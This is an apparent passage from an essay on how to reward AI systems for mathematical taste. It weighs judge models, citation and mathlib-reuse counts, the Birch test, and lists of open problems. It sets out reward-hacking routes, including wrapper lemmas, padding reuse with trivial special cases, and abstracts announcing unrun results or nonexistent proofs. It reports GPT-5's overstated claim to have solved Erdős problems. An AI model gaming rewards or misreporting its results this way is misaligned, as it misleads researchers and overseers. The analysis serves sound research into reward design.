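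*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a judge in two places. A language model first proposes a task after seeing a few related ones from an archive of earlier tasks. A second check then compares the proposal with the most similar archived tasks to determine whether it is interestingly new. The designers argue that evaluating an idea is often easier for a model than producing a good one. The check acts as a filter, so a proposal only has to pass and gains nothing from a higher score.

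A lenient filter is much safer than a strict one. If 10 of 10,000 conjectures are worthless but outscore every sound one, keeping the top ten selects only worthless ones. Keeping the top half leaves those 10 among 5,000. That still halves the reading, and people or other tests can choose among the conjectures that remain.

This protection weakens if accepted conjectures are used to generate new ones. Suppose that new conjectures resemble the ones they came from, and that worthless conjectures always pass the filter while sound ones pass half the time. The ratio of worthless to sound conjectures then doubles every round, so if about one in a thousand is worthless at the start, about half are worthless after ten rounds. Repeated filtering therefore favors conjectures that exploit the filter's errors, even though nobody trained a system against it. OMNI-EPIC's comparison with the archive should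 slow this down by rejecting near-copies, but in mathematics a worthless idea can reappear with a new name or a slightly different condition.

Using a panel of models as judges is another defence. Mishra and colleagues tried every combination of two or more of their 12 models and found that the best combinations matched the spread of human ratings about as well as one half of the human raters matched the other. One of the best combined three Mistral models with o3. The result held when they chose the combination on some problems and tested it on others. A varied panel could keep some of the disagreement that a single judge loses, and disagreement may be a useful sign that people should look at a conjecture.

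Changing the panel's members during training should also help, because a system that learns to exploit one judge's peculiar weakness gains nothing from it once that judge is replaced. But a panel doesn't protect against weaknesses that its members share. If ten judges are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores reduces the error variance by only 18 per cent compared with using a single judge. Language models from one company can give very similar ratings. Mishra and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.95 between the interest ratings of three OpenAI models, compared with 0.65 for two from Meta. Some of that similarity reflects correct judgements, but it still suggests that a panel needs models from several companies, and preferably some people.

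Human experts are most useful for checking the highest-scoring conjectures late in training. Designers should keep the experts' verdicts out of the reward so that the system cannot learn from them, and should mix in some lower-scoring conjectures without telling the experts which are which. If the experts like both kinds equally, the judge's score no longer helps to choose between them, even if it is still rising fast.

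## Rewarding citations, reuse and follow-up work

An expert can call a conjecture interesting after a minute's thought, but working on it may take a year. Designers could therefore reward an idea based on whether other people use it, rather than on what mathematicians say about it. People might use an idea by citing the paper, importing the definition into a formal library or trying to prove the conjecture. If taste means picking ideas that later prove fruitful, such use is the closest thing to a direct measurement of it. But it often comes late, and some kinds of use are easy to game.

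### A judge trained on citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations over all future years. Nobody can observe that total, so they used the counts that papers had reached by about the end of 2025. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024, and 32,182 of the pairs were in mathematics. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, and the more cited one had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own count.

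They then trained language models to read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers and pick the more cited one, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice. In the tests, a model scored only if it chose correctly with the papers in both orders, so a coin would score about 25 per cent. These are the mathematics results, in per cent, for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Main test | Papers from 2025 |
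|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on all fields | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on computer science only | 83.3 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 73.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on all fields | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on computer science only | 87.3 | not reported |

The better model is clearly good at this task, but the main test only includes pairs that differ by at least 32 citations, so it doesn't show how well the model judges closer pairs. There is little evidence for 2025. Tong and colleagues found only 104 pairs in mathematics, even after lowering the minimum difference to 12 citations. Training raised the better model's score on these pairs from 81 correct to 90. The other model did much worse on the newer papers than on the main test.

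One model predicted citations in mathematics slightly better when trained only on computer science papers than when trained on all fields. It must have picked up cues that help papers attract citations in general, which may have little to do with mathematics. Author fame can't be the only cue, since training still helped when both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist. But when the judge correctly picked Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a less prominent paper, its stated reasons included "brand power". It also correctly preferred a report on a new language model to a paper with proofs checked in Isabelle, and Tong and colleagues commend it for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". Giving less weight to such rigor makes sense for predicting citations, but rewarding mathematics this way would steer a system away from small subjects.

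### From predicting uptake to rewarding it

Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a second model, which reads a recent paper and proposes a follow-up idea as a title and abstract. The model writes eight ideas for each paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those of its untrained version, and by majority vote they preferred the trained model's in 81.5 per cent of cases. However, a version trained with a judge that had not had the citation training won 73.0 per cent. Since 50 per cent would mean no improvement, about three quarters of the gain did not depend on that training. The three evaluators were also asked the same question as the judge: which paper would collect more citations? They answered correctly for 84.4 per cent of pairs of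 real papers, but Mishra and colleagues' results on interest suggest that this accuracy may not carry over to machine-written ideas.

Another problem is that the abstracts in the published examples report results from experiments that nobody has run, such as a drop in reasoning errors. The untrained model did this too, so the reward did not teach it, but a judge that reads only abstracts cannot penalise it. In mathematics, a system trained on this reward might learn to write abstracts that announce a short proof of a famous conjecture when it has no proof, although no run has shown this.

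Training a model to predict uptake brings back the proxy that uptake was supposed to replace. The reward arrives within seconds, but it depends on whether the abstract resembles those of papers that recently gained citations quickly, not on what anyone does with the idea.

### Grassmann's forty-four years

Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published a book in 1844 that set out much of what students now learn as linear algebra. It included a new product, written a ∧ b today, that combines two directed lengths into a directed area. For two arrows in the plane,

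(a₁, a₂) ∧ (b₁, b₂) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The arrows (3, 1) and (1, 2) give 6 − 1 = 5, the area of the parallelogram they span. Swapping them gives −5. The same rules work in any number of dimensions, which was a strange idea in 1844.

Hardly anyone read Grassmann's book. He published a rewritten version in 1862, which fared little better, and in 1864 the publisher pulped about 600 unsold copies of the original. He turned increasingly to Sanskrit. After he died in 1877, his work contributed to two ideas that are now standard. Giuseppe Peano drew on it for an axiomatic definition of a vector space in 1888, and around the end of the century Élie Cartan built his calculus of differential forms on Grassmann's product.

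Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards so that a system doesn't wait for them forever. If each year's delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent, a thousand uses in 1888 are worth

1,000 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 10

uses in 1844. A routine paper that ten colleagues cite at once would earn as much as the foundations of linear algebra. Without discounting, the system would have to wait 44 years to learn that it had done well.

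A judge model trained on early citations would learn to mark down work like Grassmann's, because his book would be the losing item in a training pair from the 1860s. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers are rarely cited at first and become influential later, and they suggest modelling how citations change over time. But after twenty years with almost no citations, a neglected masterpiece has much the same citation record as a worthless book, and most neglected books are not masterpieces.

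Grassmann was partly responsible for the neglect, because his book was philosophical and very hard to read. Thurston would count that as a fault, since he thought mathematics should help other people understand. But Grassmann also had no university post, and a score based on uptake cannot separate an author's standing from the quality of the work.

Sometimes the delay comes from missing mathematics rather than from the author. He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls that the young Gauss noticed from tables of primes in the 1790s that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x. Mathematicians proved this only in 1896, because they first had to develop complex analysis. A reward that depended on a proof would have come about a century after Gauss's observation.

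### Counting uses in mathlib

Lean records every earlier item that a definition or proof depends on, so nobody has to search for citations in a formal library. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted these records for all of mathlib as of February 2026. They found 308,129 items and about 8.4 million dependencies, or roughly 27 per item.

Lean inserted 74.2 per cent of these references automatically. When someone writes a + 0 = a, for example, Lean adds references to its general notions of addition and number. The second most used item in the library, with 69,580 uses, is `Eq.refl`, which says that everything is equal to itself. "Equal to itself" topped HR's applicability measure for much the same reason. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result about recovering a number from its remainders, is not among the library's 100 most used items.

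The counts do carry some information. The real numbers and topological spaces are also among the library's most used items, and Gangloff found that measures of later use could pick out main definitions moderately well. But Li and colleagues conclude that a central position in the network reflects technical usefulness more than mathematical depth.

Rewarding imports would be even less accurate. Importing a Lean file brings in everything it contains, and the median file uses only 1.6 per cent of what it imports. An author could therefore earn rewards for hundreds of useless definitions by putting them in the same file as one popular lemma.

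An even easier trick is to write a wrapper lemma, which restates an existing result under a new name and is proved by citing the original. If a system could edit mathlib, it could define `my_refl` as a wrapper for `Eq.refl`, replace every use of the original with the wrapper, and get credit for the second most used item in the library.

A system can inflate its reuse count without permission to edit other people's files. If it has proved a lemma for every whole number n, and three other proofs use that lemma, it can add separate lemmas for n = 1 to n = 1,000, each proved by citing the general one. The count then rises from 3 to 1,003. The system could also label a lemma so that Lean's `simp` command tries it automatically, which would add a use each time the command applied it. These exploits are inferred from how the counts work, and there is no report of a system using them.

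Counting only uses in other authors' files would stop the thousand special cases. To deal with `my_refl`, a designer could remove an item and measure how much longer the remaining proofs become. Removing the wrapper doesn't lengthen them, because `Eq.refl` does the same job. But if a library contains two equally good versions of an important lemma, removing either one barely lengthens the proofs, so both score near zero. The designer would have to recognise such groups and remove them together.

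### The Birch test

Citing a paper takes a line and importing a file takes a few words. A stronger sign of worth is that experts spend their own time on a conjecture. In 2023, at a research programme in Cambridge, Yang-Hui He and other participants watched a lecture by Bryan Birch, co-author of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture about elliptic curves. Half-jokingly, they proposed a test for discoveries made with AI and named it after him. A discovery passes if it is:

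- automatic, so that the AI produces it without people intervening;
- interpretable, so that someone can state it as a precise conjecture;
- non-trivial, so that it is hard and interesting enough for the community to work on.

The first condition is very strict. *Mathematics: the Rise of the Machines* (2025) explains that people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. The second excludes systems that only make accurate predictions. In 2017 He trained a neural network to predict certain whole numbers that describe geometric shapes. Its accuracy soon passed 90 per cent, but he couldn't tell what theorem or idea it offered.

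The discovery that has come closest to passing is a pattern in elliptic curves, which are curves with equations such as y² = x³ − x. Number theorists count the solutions of such an equation among the remainders on division by a prime p, and record how far the count falls short of p:

aₚ = p − (number of solutions).

This curve has seven solutions for p = 5, so a₅ = −2. Each curve also has a rank, which is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many solutions in fractions.

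For a single curve, the values of aₚ jump about as p grows. But when He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged them over many curves with the same rank, the averages rose and fell in waves that look like a flock of starlings when plotted. They called the waves murmurations. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard tools for inspecting machine-learning models can also detect the pattern, and connects it to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

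Murmurations are interpretable, and number theorists are still working on them. They fail the test only because people steered the discovery. *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) called them the first AI-guided discovery to meet the non-triviality condition. That seems to overlook Graffiti's inequalities, which many graph theorists had worked on, although these would also have failed on automation because of Fajtlowicz's choices. The HR program reached the refactorable numbers largely by itself, but few people pursued them. As of November 2026, He knew of no major conjecture that met all three conditions.

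The non-triviality condition partly measures difficulty. Researchers at DeepMind used a neural network to help find new relations between numerical properties of knots, but in He's view these fall short on non-triviality because the team could prove the result itself. By that standard, the same conjecture would have scored higher if the team had been unable to prove it.

As a reward, the test also suffers from delay, because it takes time to see whether experts will take up a conjecture. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) proposes a computed score for non-triviality, which would be fast enough for training but is another proxy for what experts will do.

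A system could also attract follow-up work without doing better mathematics, and two hypothetical exploits show how. The easiest may be to leave simple gaps for others to fill. A conjecture with a hundred special cases, each worth a short paper, will generate more activity than one that a single proof settles. The other exploit is better presentation. The murmurations have a striking picture and a memorable name, and the composer Cheryl Frances-Hoad has named a movement of a saxophone concerto after them. This doesn't count against the mathematics, but a system rewarded for attention would have an incentive to work on its pictures and names.

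### How people raise their citation counts

People have been gaming citations for years. In 2023, Clarivate left mathematics off its annual list of highly cited researchers. The company said that mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so small increases distort the results and make the field more vulnerable to manipulation. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* quotes Clarivate's David Pendlebury, who says that one topic had come to dominate all of mathematics, with "all the markings of people gaming". The field returned to the list in 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list*, Clarivate excluded about 2,400 people across all fields that year, up from 2,000 in 2024.

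In *Citation manipulation found to be rife in math*, written for *Science*, Catanzaro (2024) described cliques of mathematicians in China, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere who boosted their colleagues' citation counts (quoted in Simanaitis, 2024, *Phony Math Citations*).

Docampo (2026), in *The Signal and the Noise*, counted each institution's papers among the most cited 1 per cent in mathematics. Stanford led in 2000–2004 with 42 and in 2010–2014 with 60. In 2020–2024 it had 35, while China Medical University in Taiwan, which had none in either earlier period, had 124. These totals alone don't show whether anyone arranged the citations, or who did, but some of the citations are hard to explain innocently. One review of membranes for absorbing carbon dioxide cited one mathematician's work 35 times and another's 20 times, though their highly cited papers had titles about inequalities for elliptic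 integrals.

Docampo's most useful warning sign is the number of citations a mathematician receives per citing paper. This ratio is between 1.1 and 1.6 for 80 per cent of mathematicians with more than 20 papers, but between 3.1 and 5.5 in his suspicious examples.

His data also show that totals reward volume. In 2023–2025 the journal *Mathematics* had 229 papers in the top 1 per cent, while *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the subject, had 10. But *Mathematics* published 13,120 papers in those years and *Annals* only 91, so the proportions of their papers in the top 1 per cent were about 1.7 and 11 per cent. A system rewarded for total citations would score higher by writing thousands of ordinary papers than a few excellent ones.

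A working group set up by the international unions for pure and applied mathematics reported on the problem in 2025. Schubotz and Solovej (2025), in *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics*, summarise its findings that gamed statistics, predatory journals and paper mills, which sell fake or worthless papers, are eroding trust in research. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) discusses a book whose contributors blame evaluation by numbers for encouraging gaming even among otherwise honest researchers. A system trained to maximise citations would be under much stronger pressure to game them and would not have those researchers' scruples.

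This history also matters for citation judges, because a review like the one on membranes adds one citation to each paper it lists. Eight such reviews could put a little-cited paper far enough ahead of an equally little-cited rival to make a training pair, and the judge would learn from that paper as an example of good taste. It is not known how many such papers are in the training data.

Docampo and a colleague are working on a repair that weights each citation by its source. A journal scores highly if influential institutions cite it, and an institution scores highly if influential journals cite it. If v lists the scores of the institutions, w those of the journals, and the matrices A and B record the citations in each direction, then

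w = Aᵀv and v = Bᵀw,

up to an overall scale. Docampo tested the weighting on 150 winners of major prizes and grants and 150 other researchers who each had more than ten highly cited papers. Of the 100 people with the highest scores, 88 were from the prize and grant group, and of the 100 with the lowest, 95 were from the other group.

Docampo's method separates the two groups well, partly because people with major prizes tend to work at prestigious institutions and the method rewards recognition from prestigious places. It would have done nothing for Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin. The test also counted only citations from mathematics journals. In the 1980s, string theorists took up the spaces whose existence follows from Shing-Tung Yau's proof of a conjecture by Eugenio Calabi, and named them Calabi–Yau manifolds. Their citations in physics journals would have added nothing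 to Yau's score.

### When machines write the citing papers

Defenders of uptake can reply that these frauds all involve signals that are easy to produce. An author can add a citation with no effort, but nobody can easily persuade dozens of independent number theorists to spend months on a worthless conjecture. This is a good reply, because experts who choose their own problems give up other work to pursue them, so their choice is stronger evidence of a problem's value than a rating or a reference.

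However, it depends on people doing the work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematical papers at once. Nobody has reported that they inflated anyone's citation count. But if each paper in a release of that size cited the same favoured definition, the definition would gain 722 citations in a day, more than 22 times the lead that Tong and colleagues required in their main test. Ordinary paper mills can be detected by the nonsense they publish, but these citations could appear in correct papers whose proofs Lean accepts, so an editor would have no obvious reason to object to them.

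This could happen without any plan to cheat. Copies of one model, like similar judges on a panel, will tend to favour the same concepts. If the decisions of n papers to cite a definition have a correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. With n = 722 and ρ = 0.5 (an invented value), that comes to about 2. There is also a risk of a loop, in which a model predicts that a concept will become popular, writes papers that use it, and then learns from the resulting counts that it was right.

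Discounting machine-written citations would help if readers could identify them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks professional organisations to develop rules on attribution, authorship, and the disclosure of tools and computing resources. Such rules would help a scorer identify machine-written citations, but authors who want to inflate a citation count are the least likely to follow them.

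Machines' use of an idea could also be useful evidence if they were penalized for each use. A designer could adapt the held-out test for compression scores by letting a prover from another company choose among many definitions, subtracting points for each one it loads, and recording which ones it keeps choosing on unseen problems. Favoring the inventor would not raise the prover's score, and results would take days instead of decades. In 1844 such a prover might have kept choosing Grassmann's product for problems about areas and volumes, even if the book's prose put human readers off. The results would still depend on which problems someone chose for the test.

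Follow-up work by human experts remains the hardest signal to fake, but it becomes less informative as machines produce more mathematics. If an expert needs two weeks to assess a paper, 722 papers take about 28 years of expert time. Most ideas in a large release would get no uptake for years because nobody had read them, and a reward that treats a lack of uptake as failure would penalize them all.

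## Rewarding the number and fame of problems solved

Designers who cannot wait for uptake can turn to questions that experts have already thought worth asking. A list of n open problems gives a simple score,

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the system has solved problem i and 0 if it hasn't, and wᵢ is that problem's weight. With equal weights, the score is the number of problems solved. If famous problems get larger weights, it also measures fame.

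AI companies and researchers use lists of open problems more than any other stand-in for importance, because each problem reflects the taste of the person who posed it. Erdős and Turán chose their conjecture from endless possible questions about whole numbers, so when Szemerédi proved it, he didn't have to persuade anyone that it mattered. Such a list also rewards new mathematics, which FERMAT's list of textbook results could not do, but only if the mathematics answers a question somebody has already asked.

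### Whose taste a list carries

Paul Erdős offered cash for solutions to many of the problems he posed, including $1,000 for the conjecture that Szemerédi proved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom now collects Erdős's problems on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. Finding it was useful, but it raised the count of solved problems by ten without any new mathematics. This is an observed case of gaming, though it happened in a public claim rather than a training run and may have been unintentional.

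Some lists of open problems reflect very little mathematical taste. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences. With at most $50 of computing per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 30 per cent of them, GPT-5.5 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent. The best run therefore settled about 148 open conjectures for at most $24,600, or roughly $170 each. Some of these may matter, but a program like HR, some of whose inventions the encyclopedia had accepted, can invent sequences and conjectures about them within minutes, so anyone could raise their count by generating new conjectures and then solving them.

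*ProofCouncil* (2026), a study of an AI agent for open problems, used a more selective list. Its researchers asked every member of the mathematics department at ETH Zurich for open problems that they wanted an AI system to attempt. Contributions from elsewhere and three Erdős problems brought the total to 33. Mathematicians had responded to 21 of the outputs, judging 5 to be complete solutions and 2 more to be promising. Five is far fewer than 148, but most of the problems on this list came from working mathematicians who wanted them solved.

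A system can also score by misreading a problem. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that collects open problems from papers and tries to solve them. Its audit accepts a solution only if the proof is substantially correct and the source supports the problem under its intended reading. The second condition matters because authors often state open questions carelessly. AM's version of Goldbach's conjecture, taken literally, allowed sums of any number of primes and was therefore trivial. A system that searched thousands of papers for such slips could collect many correct but worthless solutions. *Bolzano*'s audit guards against this, but it is not evidence that any system has done it deliberately.

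### Grades of importance

One remedy is to grade the problems and give the better ones more weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, does this for a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board reviews how notable they are. The lowest grade accepted is "Moderately Interesting". Epoch AI says the grades rely on mathematicians' opinions. It also presents the fixed list as a denominator for AI results, because impressive successes alone do not show how many comparable problems the systems failed to solve.

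Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a program can check, so that nobody has to read machine-written proofs. A counterexample or a graph with some rare property qualifies, but a new theory does not. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath*, the first set leans towards combinatorics and number theory because the team found the most suitable problems there. Anyone can buy access to the checking programs, and Epoch lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far. A correct solution found with a checker's help still counts, but a system trained against a checker would be rewarded for exploiting any bug in it, so the highest grades would need a human check too.

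A scheme from Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind grades a result's significance separately from how much of the work the AI did on its own. *Bolzano* applies it to eight problems that its system had solved, sometimes with strategic guidance from experts. It rates six results as "publishable research" and five as essentially autonomous. Separate grades are sensible, since an AI can produce a trivial result entirely on its own. However, "publishable" is a very loose standard when some journals publish thousands of papers a year.

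Grades rank problems, but they do not specify how many lower-grade problems equal one higher-grade problem. Suppose one system solves 40 problems of the lowest grade and another solves 2 of the highest. If a top-grade problem counts as much as 10 of the lowest, the first system wins by 40 to 20. If it counts as much as 30, the second wins by 60 to 40. The result therefore depends on the weights, and whoever chooses them has to rely on taste, as HR's users did.

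### Four thousand problems and 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, expanding its evaluations after the model reached the ceiling on existing benchmarks. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published a count of 372 families of manuscripts. The manuscript count is almost twice as high because a family can contain a main result along with its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs.

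Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees chose to release the results they thought especially significant and grouped them into families. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also describes the manuscripts as the results the company judged significant enough to publish. The selection of the 722 therefore reflects the taste of OpenAI's staff, and the release cannot show whether the model could have made that selection by itself.

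It is less clear who chose the 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because these were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's query about it. If the mathematicians are right, the number of solved problems means less, because a system that writes its own problems can favour those it can solve. But it would also be rare evidence that a model can ask research questions that surprise experts.

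For an earlier release, in August 2026, OpenAI had relied partly on the age of the problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents a selection of ten results, each of which solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that there had been no progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade, and that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. He added that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds, each solution costs $20,000. Age is also an ambiguous sign of a problem's worth, since a problem can stay open for decades because it is deep or because hardly anyone has tried it.

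In October OpenAI disclosed the approximate number of problems attempted, which was an improvement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model is good at important problems in general or only at certain kinds. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes evaluating models on randomly sampled conjectures instead. The researchers used language models to extract 3,030 conjectures from recent preprints and remove those that were not really open or came from outside mathematics, which left 1,924. Random sampling prevents a company from reporting only its successes, but it doesn't ensure that the average conjecture is worth solving. To address this, the researchers had GPT-5 Mini estimate how interesting each conjecture was, which brings back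 the problems of judge models.

Correctness was less of a problem than one might have expected. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours of releasing them. OpenAI later corrected others whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, and Sutherland expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but with some serious errors.

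### What fame adds

The attention given to the most famous problems influenced what companies tried. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports OpenAI's own account that it aimed its model at the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the attempt. Solving one first had become more valuable to the company, though the problems were no more important than before.

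People also began to score the October release by fame almost at once. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi cites a count crediting the release with solving 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. He also reports that someone asked two language models to rank the mathematical discoveries of the past three years, and that 59 of one model's top 100 came from that day's release. Gangloff's experiments suggest that such a ranking partly measures how well known each problem was beforehand. If a designer used the ranking as a reward, a system could hypothetically score well by attaching each result to a famous name, however weak the connection.

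Fame was a reasonable guide in this case. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, has no zeros in a strip of fixed width. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that gets ever thinner. The result is famous because of its link to the Riemann hypothesis, but it would also give much better estimates of how many primes there are below a large number. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said it would have earned a person an immediate Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

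Another claimed result concerns multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers). The number of steps grows roughly as n raised to some power, and the result lowers the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. When n is a million, this cuts the main term by a factor of about 5, but the new method also has overheads that the power does not include. According to thezvi, nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice. The result may still be important because few people expected such a large improvement, but calling it "faster matrix multiplication" makes it seem more immediately useful than it is.

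### FAR's filter

A system called FAR tries to judge automatically how interesting problems are. Techno-Science describes a trial in which researchers gave FAR a subject, combinatorics, and let it find the problems. It started with 51,110 papers, kept 5,245 relevant ones and extracted 6,453 possible open problems. After checking whether each was still open, it had 4,717 left.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
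|---|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 4,717 | |
| Answers presented as new | 1,050 | 22% |
| Answers accepted by checking agents | 598 | 57% |
| Results judged interesting | 77 | 13% |

FAR kept 1.6 per cent of the problems it attempted, while OpenAI has about 9 families for every 100 problems its model attempted. These rates are weak evidence of which system is better, because the problem lists differed and one problem can lead to several manuscripts. The more useful comparison is that FAR separately tested results for interest after they had passed a test of correctness. A score that treats every problem equally would have counted all 521 results FAR dropped at this last stage as solved problems.

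FAR's developers examined 15 results that they found particularly interesting. All 15 were correct, but someone else had obtained one of them a few months earlier, and the automatic searches had missed it. Finding no errors is stronger evidence of correctness than the small sample suggests. Selecting interesting results could easily favour errors, because a false proof of a bold claim looks more exciting than a true proof of a modest one.

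Suppose half of the 1,050 answers had been wrong, the checking agents had accepted 5 per cent of those, and all the wrong answers they accepted had then passed as interesting. About 26 of the 77 would be wrong. A random sample of 15 would be entirely correct about once in a thousand tries, and choosing the most exciting results should make errors easier to find. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a failure of that size.

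It is much weaker evidence that FAR can recognise interesting mathematics. The developers picked the 15 themselves, so their approval shows only that the 77 included some results they liked. They might have liked just as many of the 521 that FAR dropped. To find out, they could mix results from both groups and ask other combinatorialists to rate them, without telling them which group each came from.

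### Tao's five goals

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) explains why even a perfect count of solved problems would be an inadequate goal. He starts with the obvious goal and revises it four times, each time because a system could meet the previous version without giving mathematicians what they want.

His first version rewards solving as many unsolved problems as possible. It also rewards wrong solutions, and mathematicians already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. The second version therefore requires people or proof assistants to verify the solutions. A verifiable reward in Lean can already do this.

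The second version fails when a proof is correct but nobody understands it. Tao reports that the Erdős website contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, from the October release, has removed some technical difficulties from his work. But he doesn't know whether anyone understands it, and at the time nobody had finished checking it. Kim can use the statement in the meantime, so a proof that nobody understands still has some value, but it doesn't show him how to prove the next case.

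Tao's third version requires authors to communicate the solutions clearly, which early machine-written papers often fail to do. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A paper can also present a different argument from the proof that was checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the argument in the paper, though he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

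Exposition can also be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. Tao worries that a system trained to write readable proofs would omit these signs and make the hard steps look as routine as the easy ones. Such proofs would be pleasant to read but hard to learn from, and Kinnear and Inglis's results suggest that readers might not notice.

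The fourth version therefore also requires other mathematicians to digest and accept the result. Authors can encourage this by describing their insights and false starts, but they and their tools cannot do it for the community. An accepted result may still sit in a journal in an awkward form, so the fifth version requires it to become part of the definitive theory of its field, a process Tao calls canonicalization. This involves restating the result, finding its right proof, connecting it to related results and teaching it as part of the standard toolkit. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

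A reward for the first theorem about primes would have been given long before mathematicians knew to build on the property that now defines a prime.

Tao also explains why simply counting solved problems used to work reasonably well. People often had to invent a technique to solve a hard problem, and they trained students and wrote textbooks along the way, so progress on one goal usually meant progress on the others. He thinks AI is especially likely to break this link, because generative systems are good at producing work that looks satisfactory whether or not it is, and the companies that build them profit from achievements that are easy to quote.

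Suppose that solving a problem by hand takes three years and yields two reusable techniques on average. A subject with 100 solved problems will then have about 200 techniques, so either count gives a fair estimate of the other. If a system solves another 100 problems in a week, the number of solved problems doubles, but people will still know how to use only about 200 techniques until they have studied the new proofs.

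The argument is persuasive, but none of the five goals includes a criterion for which problems deserve the effort. They all begin with solving unsolved problems, and the four revisions add conditions on what happens to the solutions. Canonicalization eventually filters out dull results, which seldom reach textbooks, but too late to help anyone choose a problem. Tao makes clear that theory-building needs a separate analysis, which he does not attempt in the essay.

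### Definitions worth zero points

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) thinks mathematicians were using the wrong score long before AI arrived. He says the profession gives the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems, while definitions are worth "zero points" and explaining other people's work counts against you. He distinguishes official mathematics, the formal deductions in papers, from secret mathematics, the human work of intuition that produces them.

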